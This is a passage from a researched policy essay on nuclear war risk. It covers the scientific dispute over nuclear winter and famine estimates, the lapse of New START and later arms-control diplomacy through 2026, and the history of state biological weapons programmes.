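How long smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. Rain and other processes clear most soot from the lower atmosphere in about a week, but in the dry stratosphere it can stay for years. Smoke is most likely to get that high from a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides. The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 sent smoke up an estimated 9 to 12 km, close to the bottom of the stratosphere. Black soot can then climb further because it absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it. Smoke from Australia's 2019–20 wildfires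 rose from 14 to 30 km in this way, although only about 2.5% of it was black carbon. Some simulations of nuclear war assume pure black carbon, which would rise faster and stay up longer.

### The dispute over the fires

Much of the argument concerns one scenario, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Researchers at Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research expected this to put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the planet. Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory simulated the fireball, the fires and the rising smoke in detail in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather could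 remove it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already at 9 to 13 km and found effects similar to those in earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree much less about what soot does at high altitude than about the fires and the soot they produce, as Hess (2020) points out in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*.

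Alan Robock of Rutgers and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had used too little fuel and too much wind, and had simulated only 40 minutes of fire. The team had also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which pushes smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos team added simulations with more fuel and defended the short runs by arguing that most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere does so early. They noted that they had assumed all the fuel became soot, which overstates the amount. They agreed that the cloud effect needed more research. They also agreed that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete.

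Leaving out the cloud effect is a serious gap, since later simulations show that it can raise a smoke plume by several kilometres. But including it does not settle the matter in Robock's favour. Wagman and colleagues (2020) included it in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* and found negligible climate effects from weaker fires. When enough soot reached the stratosphere in their simulations, the disruption lasted about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier work.

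The Los Alamos team cites wildfires as evidence against strong cooling, while the Rutgers group says they show that smoke can rise and spread as its models predict. The National Academies used satellite data to estimate that 28% of the smoke from the Australian fires reached the stratosphere, give or take 27 percentage points, which is too imprecise to help either side much.

*Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues that simulated a nuclear war on the Russia–Ukraine border. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average in the first year, with falls of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the disruption lasted about six years. The study does not resolve the dispute either, because the simulation began with 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere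 and so cannot show whether real fires would put that much there.

The Los Alamos scenario is also a poor guide to a war between great powers, which could use many more warheads, most of them far more powerful than 15 kilotons. Larger and hotter fires send smoke higher, so the case against nuclear winter is weaker for a war that burns hundreds of large cities than for a small regional exchange. Reisner himself told Eos, a science news magazine, that it was still unresolved how a nuclear exchange would affect the climate.

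### From cooling to famine

The best-known famine estimates, which the National Academies cite, come from Xia and colleagues (2022) in *Nature Food*. They started with six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, so the dispute over the fires affects all their results. They used a climate model to estimate how each amount would change temperature, sunlight and rainfall, then a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a fishery model to estimate the catch at sea.

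Average temperatures over farmland fell by as much as 1.5°C in the smallest case and 14.8°C in the largest. For comparison, the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder during the last Ice Age. In the smallest case, calories from the main crops fell by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, they fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish could not make up for the loss, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

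To estimate deaths from smaller harvests, Xia and colleagues assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that international food trade would stop. In the version below, each country gives people half the grain it would normally feed to livestock. It then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Power of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food by end of second year |
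|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war with attacks on the United States, Russia, China and four American allies. None is a forecast, and all use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. The 4,400 warheads in the last row are more than twice the 2,000 in the National Academies' scenario for a large exchange between major powers, partly because the committee expected states to hold back about half their arsenals.

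The estimates leave out some changes that would save lives, such as farmers switching to hardier crops. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground as soot heated the stratosphere and sped up ozone loss. The ultraviolet light looks like the smaller problem. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, suggests that ultraviolet light would damage crops only in the most severe scenarios.

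### How the surrounding war adds to the famine

Stopping trade would cause hunger even with normal harvests. Xia and colleagues calculated that if no food had crossed a border in 2010, countries could have fed only 94.8% of the world's people, leaving about 350 million without food. That is more than the 255 million deaths in the table's smallest war, in which people eat some of the grain normally fed to livestock. In that scenario, countries could feed everyone by sharing food evenly, so the 255 million deaths depend on the assumption that trade stops.

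Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the harvest could in theory feed everyone. People would have to eat all the crops they now feed to animals, waste nothing at home and share food equally across the world. Without trade, 2.5 billion people would have no food. Governments would fall far short of sharing food equally. At least 720 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world grew more than enough. But at the same level of cooling, how many of those 2.5 billion people got food would depend on politics and transport. With 150 million tonnes, there would be too little food however countries shared it.

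*Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war* (Hochman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a model of the world economy and also found a large effect from trade. The world's food supply fell by a few percentage points if trade continued, and by several times as much if it broke down. An export ban protects voters at home, but it raises prices abroad and gives other exporters a reason to impose their own. Countries in Africa and the Middle East that import much of their food would suffer badly, even though the cooling would be worst further north.

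A great-power war makes it more realistic to assume that trade would stop. After an exchange confined to India and Pakistan, most of the world's ports and merchant ships would still work. In a war between the United States and China or Russia, navies might have spent weeks sinking or blockading ships before the first nuclear explosion, and ports would be obvious targets. Farmers would also run short of diesel, fertiliser and spare parts just as the cold made farming harder. Much smaller wars have already disrupted trade. The National Academies note that the war in Ukraine disrupted almost a third of the world's wheat market and that attacks on Red Sea shipping can push up fertiliser prices.

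Failures in one system can also spread to others. Ports cannot unload grain without electricity, and importers cannot pay for it if their banks have stopped working. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that such failures could overwhelm governments after even a limited nuclear exchange, because modern supply systems put efficiency ahead of resilience.

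### Foods and countries that could withstand the cold

Some foods need little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on wood, bacteria can turn natural gas into protein, and factories can break plant fibre down into sugar. Seaweed needs some light but no farmland. Xia and colleagues left all of these out of their estimates. They thought such foods could save many lives if production was already running, but that it would be hard to switch in time for the second year, when stored food would have run out. Rationing from the first day would allow more time to switch. The factory-made foods also need power, gas and machinery, so a war that destroyed industry could make them impossible to produce.

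Managing fisheries better is a simpler precaution. The National Academies describe research in which 150 million tonnes of soot would cut the world's catch by 30%, and eventually by 70% if hungry countries fished already depleted seas harder. Letting fish stocks recover before a war would leave a reserve that is more useful for protein than for calories.

Whether a country could feed itself would depend on how much soot the war produced. With 5 million tonnes, the United States would have 71% more food calories than in 2010 if people ate half the grain meant for livestock, because American livestock eat so much grain. With 47 million tonnes, it would have 79% less, China 82% less and Russia 89% less, while France would have 11% more. With 150 million tonnes, the American, Chinese and Russian food supplies would fall by about 99%. India's would fall by 65%, the smallest loss of any nuclear-armed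 country.

Australia does unusually well in the largest case, because wheat would provide almost half its calories and in the model the cooling barely reduces its wheat harvest. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. These results are less certain than they look, because the model uses spring wheat to represent all wheat and assumes that farms can still get fuel and fertiliser. Both countries might also have to feed large numbers of refugees.

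### Recovery and a second shock

The world wars are weak evidence about recovery from a nuclear winter, even though Western Europe and Japan recovered quickly after 1945 and the wars barely show on a graph of world population. In 1945 the United States still had food, fuel and money to send abroad, and farmers could plant again in a normal climate. After the largest war in the famine study, most countries could feed fewer than a quarter of their people, the cold would last for more than a decade, and the United States would be among the countries with almost no harvest. Countries also depend on one another for medicines and machine parts far more than in 1945. They could help one another after a small nuclear exchange, but not if most of them were starving.

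Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* argues that the harm from nuclear war grows faster than the size of the war. The famine estimates support this only up to a point. The smallest war in the table leaves about 2.5 million people without food per warhead and the largest about 1.2 million, because the number of people who can starve is limited. The argument is stronger for recovery, since each additional ruined country needs help and can no longer help others.

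Suppose a new infectious disease appeared two years after a large war. Hunger would weaken people's resistance to infection, and many survivors would be living in crowded camps without clean water or working sewers. With so many laboratories destroyed, doctors might take months to identify the disease. A vaccine would probably take longer to develop than it did for Covid-19, when researchers had electricity, chemical suppliers and cargo flights. An epidemic would also take workers away from planting and harvesting, which could make the famine worse. But the disease would spread more slowly between regions if few people were travelling, and a well-fed island could close its borders. There is too little research to say how these effects would balance.

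### Mass death and extinction

Published estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from zero to the whole human population, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon. The famine study does not support the top of that range. In its worst case, 5.3 billion of 6.7 billion people have no food. Subtracting those killed directly from the rest still leaves about a billion people. Even if only a tenth of them survived, roughly 100 million people would be left.

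Toon compares nuclear winter with the aftermath of the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago and wiped out about 75% of known species. The asteroid's effects were physically similar but more extreme, and the species alive then, unlike humans, could not store grain or build greenhouses. A nuclear war would cause human extinction only if every group of survivors died, including those in places that no warhead hit and where some crops still grew.

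Ord gave a similar reason for not rating the existential risk from nuclear war higher. He knew of no scientifically established way for an all-out war with present arsenals to kill everyone, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. His argument relies on current scientific knowledge, and for decades scientists did not know about nuclear winter. It also applies only to present arsenals, which Ord expects to grow, perhaps by a great deal.

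## How war breaks nuclear arms control and sometimes prompts it

The size of a future nuclear war depends partly on arms control, meaning agreements between rivals to limit their weapons or how they use them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The war in Ukraine had already stopped much of it from working, but the COVID-19 pandemic, China's nuclear build-up and US government decisions also helped to end it.

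### What caps and inspections provide

A cap limits how many weapons each side can have ready. Verification lets each side check, through inspections, data exchanges and monitoring, whether the other is complying. Together they make a rival's forces predictable. A planner who knows the other side has about 1,500 warheads ready can plan against that number, while one who is guessing will tend to plan against the highest number that seems possible.

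Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia's SS-18 missiles carry five warheads each, to stay within the New START limit, although each can carry ten. Under the treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases at short notice, pick a missile and count its warheads.

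Without inspections, uncertainty alone can make arsenals grow. Suppose two countries have 1,550 warheads each and want only to stay equal, but each knows the other's total to within 10%. If they take turns building up to the highest number the other might have, the first country goes to 1,705, the second to about 1,875, and the first to about 2,060. Real governments don't always try to match each other. For decades China kept around 200 warheads because it wanted only enough to retaliate.

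Conflict tends to remove these protections in stages. First governments refuse to discuss nuclear weapons during the fighting, then inspections and data exchanges stop, then each side plans for the worst, and eventually the arsenals grow. The first two stages are easy to find in the history of New START, but there is less evidence so far for the last two.

### How New START came apart

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the New START treaty in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed (ready-to-use) warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each to 800 launchers, deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. In 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years.

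The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear bases in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Washington broke off talks on strategic stability. The two sides had met three times for these talks under Joe Biden, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), an article from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control. In August 2022, Russia refused to reopen its bases to inspectors, arguing that sanctions and visa rules kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States.

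Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty in February 2023. He said Russia could not allow American inspections while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack the bomber bases that inspectors wanted to visit. The accusation suited him, but information about a bomber base is useful to anyone planning to attack it, so a government at war will be reluctant to admit inspectors from a country that is arming its enemy.

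Russia promised to stay within the caps, but both countries stopped sharing data on their deployed warheads and launchers that year, so each country and outside researchers had to rely more on estimates.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, to allow time for negotiations. Donald Trump never accepted. He wanted any new agreement to include China, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said real arms control was impossible without it. China refused to join because its arsenal was much smaller, and urged the United States to accept Putin's proposal. The treaty then expired, ending more than half a century of limits that began with the SALT I agreement of 1972.

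On the same day, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed to reopen a high-level military channel closed since 2021. Russian officials have since said that Russia will stay within the main limits as long as the United States does, but neither side can now inspect the other to check. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks in the current conditions.

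### How much of this the war caused

New START allowed only one extension, so it would have expired in February 2026 even if Russia had never invaded Ukraine. The pandemic had already stopped inspections. The war's main effects were to keep them from restarting, end the data exchanges, and take up years in which the United States and Russia could have negotiated a replacement. New START had taken only about a year to negotiate.

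The war is harder to blame for what happened in 2025 and 2026. Russia was still fighting when it offered to keep the limits, and the American objection was about China. Trump had already tried and failed to get a three-way agreement in his first term, before the invasion. Without the war, he might well have let the treaty lapse for the same reason, though a different president might have had a successor treaty ready by then, since the talks that Washington broke off in 2022 were the obvious place to prepare one.

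China's build-up also began before the invasion. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* traces it to military reforms in 2016 and reports that China has been adding missile silos since 2020. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China did not continue the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Rivalry over a possible war was enough to end them, even though no war had broken out between the two countries or their partners.

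### Arsenals after the treaty

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. The table's estimates come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated. The military stockpile includes deployed and stored warheads. The last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
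|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The table's American and Russian figures for deployed warheads exceed New START's limit of 1,550, but they don't show that either country broke the treaty. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, while the table includes all the weapons kept at bomber bases. The American figure also includes about 100 short-range bombs in Europe. The treaty never covered short-range weapons, although a country losing a conventional war might well use them first. Russia has about 1,800 of them.

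The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Part of the increase came from new information about Russian weapons that may already have existed, so it is weaker evidence of an arms race than it seems. China's estimated stockpile grew from 600 to 620.

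Russia and the United States could quickly make larger increases and exceed the old cap by loading reserve warheads onto existing missiles. Russia has about 810 long-range warheads in reserve, and most of the 1,930 US reserve warheads are for long-range weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that deployments by both countries will rise. Putting several warheads on each missile in a silo also makes a first strike more tempting, because one incoming warhead could destroy all of them on the ground.

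Some American advocates of a larger nuclear arsenal present it as a response to China's build-up. China worries about keeping enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike. American plans for missile defence add to that worry, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived. In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Putin jointly criticised Trump's proposed missile shield as a threat to strategic stability, according to Gulf Today (2026). Each of these steps would make sense to the governments involved even if the war in Ukraine ended.

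The war in Ukraine has slowed part of Russia's nuclear programme. Its new Sarmat intercontinental missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Kristensen and Korda blame sanctions, poor industrial performance and competition from factories making conventional weapons for the war. The large increase in Russian short-range nuclear weapons that American officials predicted in 2020 has not happened either. The delay may not last, because the army's heavy losses give Russia a reason to rely more on nuclear threats.

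The CSIS war games about Taiwan suggested that more warheads would not necessarily make nuclear use more likely. A larger arsenal would have more effect on how much damage a war did if it spread to cities, and on leaders who feared that an enemy could destroy their weapons before they could fire them.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, for their first three-way summit. Their joint declaration reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The rest of the declaration covered United Nations reform, refined oil supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

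The declaration contains no limits on weapons, no inspections and no timetable for the dialogue. It does not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran. Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

The same three governments, along with Britain and France, had already made this statement about nuclear war in January 2022. That version also set a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and within a year American officials worried that it might use a nuclear weapon. Repeating the statement is therefore a weak safeguard.

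Little had come of the summit by early December. The day after it, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He also said the meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). On 26 November, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) quoted Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov as saying that no separate three-way consultations were planned, though the foreign ministries could arrange further steps themselves.

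China is the main obstacle to a three-way cap. It has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. Xi left this condition out of his statement before the summit, but Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. The Hindustan Times article predicts that China won't negotiate until it has about as many deployed warheads as the other two, perhaps around 2035. If so, a cap would come too late to prevent China's build-up.

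Smaller agreements look more achievable. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China, Russia and the United States could notify one another before missile launches, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily warned the United States before test launches in 2024 and 2026. China could also open a round-the-clock centre for urgent nuclear messages, like those in Washington and Moscow. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism at Shenzhen. Launch notifications and a message centre would not limit anyone's arsenal, but they would help with false alarms, which become most dangerous during a conventional war.

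### Nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. The United States and China signed but have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, during the war in Ukraine, saying it wanted to match the American position. None of the three has announced a nuclear explosion since China's last test in 1996.

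Restraint on nuclear testing is now in doubt. American officials allege that China secretly carried out a banned test in 2020, which Beijing denies. Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis", as the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) recounts. American and Chinese officials have quietly discussed the allegation on the sidelines of other meetings.

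The dispute is hard to settle from a distance. Seismometers can detect large underground explosions, but a very small one might go undetected or look like something else. The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force. A return to open testing could harm the United States more than its rivals. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so Chinese weapons designers probably have more to learn from new ones.

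### What other countries have learned from the wars

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left thousands of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them, so Ukraine never had a working deterrent, and it would have faced enormous pressure if it had tried to build one. Ukraine gave the weapons up in the 1990s, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in return to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government without nuclear weapons could easily conclude that such promises are worth little.

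Russia's nuclear weapons have also protected it during its invasion of Ukraine. The United States and its allies armed Ukraine but did not send troops to fight, partly because they feared nuclear war. This may be the more worrying lesson for countries near a nuclear-armed rival, because it suggests that even powerful partners will not fight for them.

The attacks on Iran could encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons or discourage them from trying. The United States and Israel attacked Iran when it had enriched uranium close to weapons grade but had no bomb, while nobody has attacked North Korea, which has about 60 warheads. A threatened government might conclude that it should finish a bomb as quickly as it can. It might instead conclude that trying to build one invites an attack before the bomb is ready, which may discourage governments that would have to start from nothing.

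Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran restricted inspections after the bombing and now refuses to readmit inspectors until the current war ends. Like Russia, it objects that its enemies are attacking the places inspectors would visit. Bombing can delay a weapon by destroying enrichment machinery, but without inspections it is much harder to know what happened to the uranium.

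So far the clearest response elsewhere has been to seek the protection of countries that already have nuclear weapons. SIPRI reports that Germany and several other European states want closer nuclear cooperation with France or Britain. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's nuclear arsenal and said his government would stop publishing its size. Belarus says it hosts Russian nuclear weapons. These arrangements put more countries under nuclear protection without adding nuclear powers, but they work only if the protected countries trust their protector.

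A great-power war could destroy allies' trust in American protection. If the United States abandoned Taiwan to avoid a nuclear attack, for example, Japan and South Korea would have a strong reason to build their own weapons, and both have the necessary industry. An increase from nine nuclear states to twelve would raise the number of possible pairs of opponents from 36 to 66. Most of those pairs would never come close to war, but each new arsenal would add risks of accident, theft and misjudgement.

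### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT meet every few years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks of negotiations without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said a very important reason was a line in the draft barring Iran from ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

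War also contributed to the failure in 2022, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. But the 2015 conference failed over a proposed meeting on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, which the United States opposed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the latest failure on both the Iran war and the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious discussion of disarmament. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that by the end, negotiators had even dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

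The treaty remains in force without a conference document, and governments expressed support for it throughout the meeting. But the bargain behind it has been damaged. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them partly because the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and they now show little sign of doing so.

### Agreements made after crises and during wars

Several of the most important nuclear agreements followed a dangerous crisis or were reached while one superpower was fighting a war against forces the other was arming.

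| Agreement | Conflict at the time | How countries could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis | Nothing to check |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis | Air samples, seismometers and satellites |
| NPT, 1968 | Vietnam War | Inspections in countries without nuclear weapons |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Vietnam War | Mainly satellites |
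| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Soviet war in Afghanistan | Inspections on the ground |

The Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev enough to make agreement urgent, but they still disagreed over how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept under a complete test ban. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by banning tests only in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without inspections. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing continued underground and arsenals kept growing for more than two decades.

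The Vietnam War resembles the war in Ukraine because the Soviet Union armed North Vietnam while American soldiers fought it. On 8 May 1972 President Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, which Soviet supply ships used. Less than three weeks later he signed SALT I in Moscow, freezing the number of long-range missile launchers. Both Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, chose to keep arms control separate from the war. Brezhnev did so because he wanted American recognition as an equal, and because Nixon had just visited China, by then a Soviet enemy.

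The United States and the Soviet Union could also agree to a freeze because the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, so neither side would be left far behind, and because each could count the other's launchers by satellite without sending inspectors. The agreement didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides kept adding them, so the total number of deployed warheads rose.

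Two Soviet invasions disrupted arms control with the United States. The two countries were about to announce the SALT talks in August 1968 when Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia. President Lyndon Johnson called off the announcement, and the talks began more than a year later. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the SALT II treaty. The Senate never ratified it, but both countries broadly kept to its limits for several years.

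Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986. Their summit led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspectors into both countries. The war had helped to prevent ratification of SALT II, signed in 1979, but it did not prevent this more ambitious agreement. The main change was that Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and get out of Afghanistan.

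These cases make it hard to argue that the war in Ukraine made a successor to New START impossible. Putin's offer and the Shenzhen summit also suggest that the leaders can discuss nuclear weapons during the war. The larger problem is that most of the Cold War agreements on arsenals involved two roughly equal countries. A cap now has to satisfy three, including China, which has far fewer warheads than the others and is determined to catch up. A cap on launchers might be easier. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks that China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 even if it filled all its launchers. Satellites could help to count the launchers, but not the warheads inside them.

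### If the great powers were fighting each other

A direct war would remove conditions that Cold War negotiators took for granted. No government would admit enemy inspectors to its missile bases, and either side might attack the satellites the other uses to count launchers. Communication channels have a better chance of surviving. The United States and Russia have kept several Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risk throughout the war in Ukraine. In a direct war, their message centres could still help to arrange a ceasefire or explain an accidental launch, although these measures have never been tested in such a war.

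Enemies can also avoid using a weapon without negotiating. In World War II, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against one another's armies, mainly because each expected retaliation. Japan used gas against China, which could not retaliate with gas. The 1925 treaty against chemical warfare seems to have mattered less than the fear of retaliation.

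After a great-power war, the surviving powers might want arms control badly enough to accept limits on their own weapons. In 1922, with memories of World War I still fresh, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear energy under international control. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its own bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years later.

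## How war changes the risk of biological catastrophe

War can raise biological risk by pushing states to build biological weapons, by making laboratory accidents more likely and easier to hide, and by spreading natural disease among soldiers and refugees. Satellites can count missile silos, but a laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Governments have therefore often had to guess whether their rivals were developing such weapons, and in wartime they have tended to assume the worst.

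The harm a release could do depends heavily on whether the disease spreads from person to person. If it doesn't, the harm stays fairly close to the place of release. A contagious disease could reach countries that had no part in the war, so contagious diseases account for most of the catastrophic risk.

### Fear of a rival's programme

As many as 23 states may have had biological weapons programmes in the past century, most of them small. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded Japan's programme, argued that other powers were developing germ weapons and that Japan had to keep up. He took the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use, as a sign that they worked. His Unit 731, based in occupied Manchuria, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments, and Japanese forces spread disease in Chinese cities. The Soviet Union had indeed started a programme in 1925, according to *Legacy and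 impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, but China, the country Japan attacked, posed no such threat.

After the war, the United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for their data, which it wanted to keep from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union convicted 12 Japanese military personnel at a trial in Khabarovsk. *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities* also describes another explanation for the immunity, the researcher Valerie Cranmer's argument that prosecutors lacked the clear legal framework they had used against Nazi doctors.

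Britain's fears of German biological weapons had less basis, since Germany did little offensive work and Hitler forbade it. In 1934 the journalist Wickham Steed claimed that German agents had practised spreading bacteria in the London and Paris underground railways. British officials began planning defences, and in 1940 a secret group started work on weapons for retaliation. Its tests left a Scottish island closed to the public until 1990.

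American officials also expected a German attack. In 1943 they opened a research centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland, which employed some 4,000 people. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, commanders wanted to inoculate their troops against a toxin they thought Germany might use. British experts saw no need, and no attack came. The programme continued after the war. Interest in it rose again during the Korean War and in the early 1960s, and President Richard Nixon did not end offensive work until 1969.

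After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran what became the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Many worked for an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. Its deputy head, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no programme. The FBI may have encouraged this belief. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, it used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work. Soviet biologists also had their own reason to support the programme, because military money could help them catch up with the West in genetics.

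Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost their experts after the American programme ended. They learned the scale of the Soviet one only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* reports that President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed ever since the Biological Weapons Convention began.

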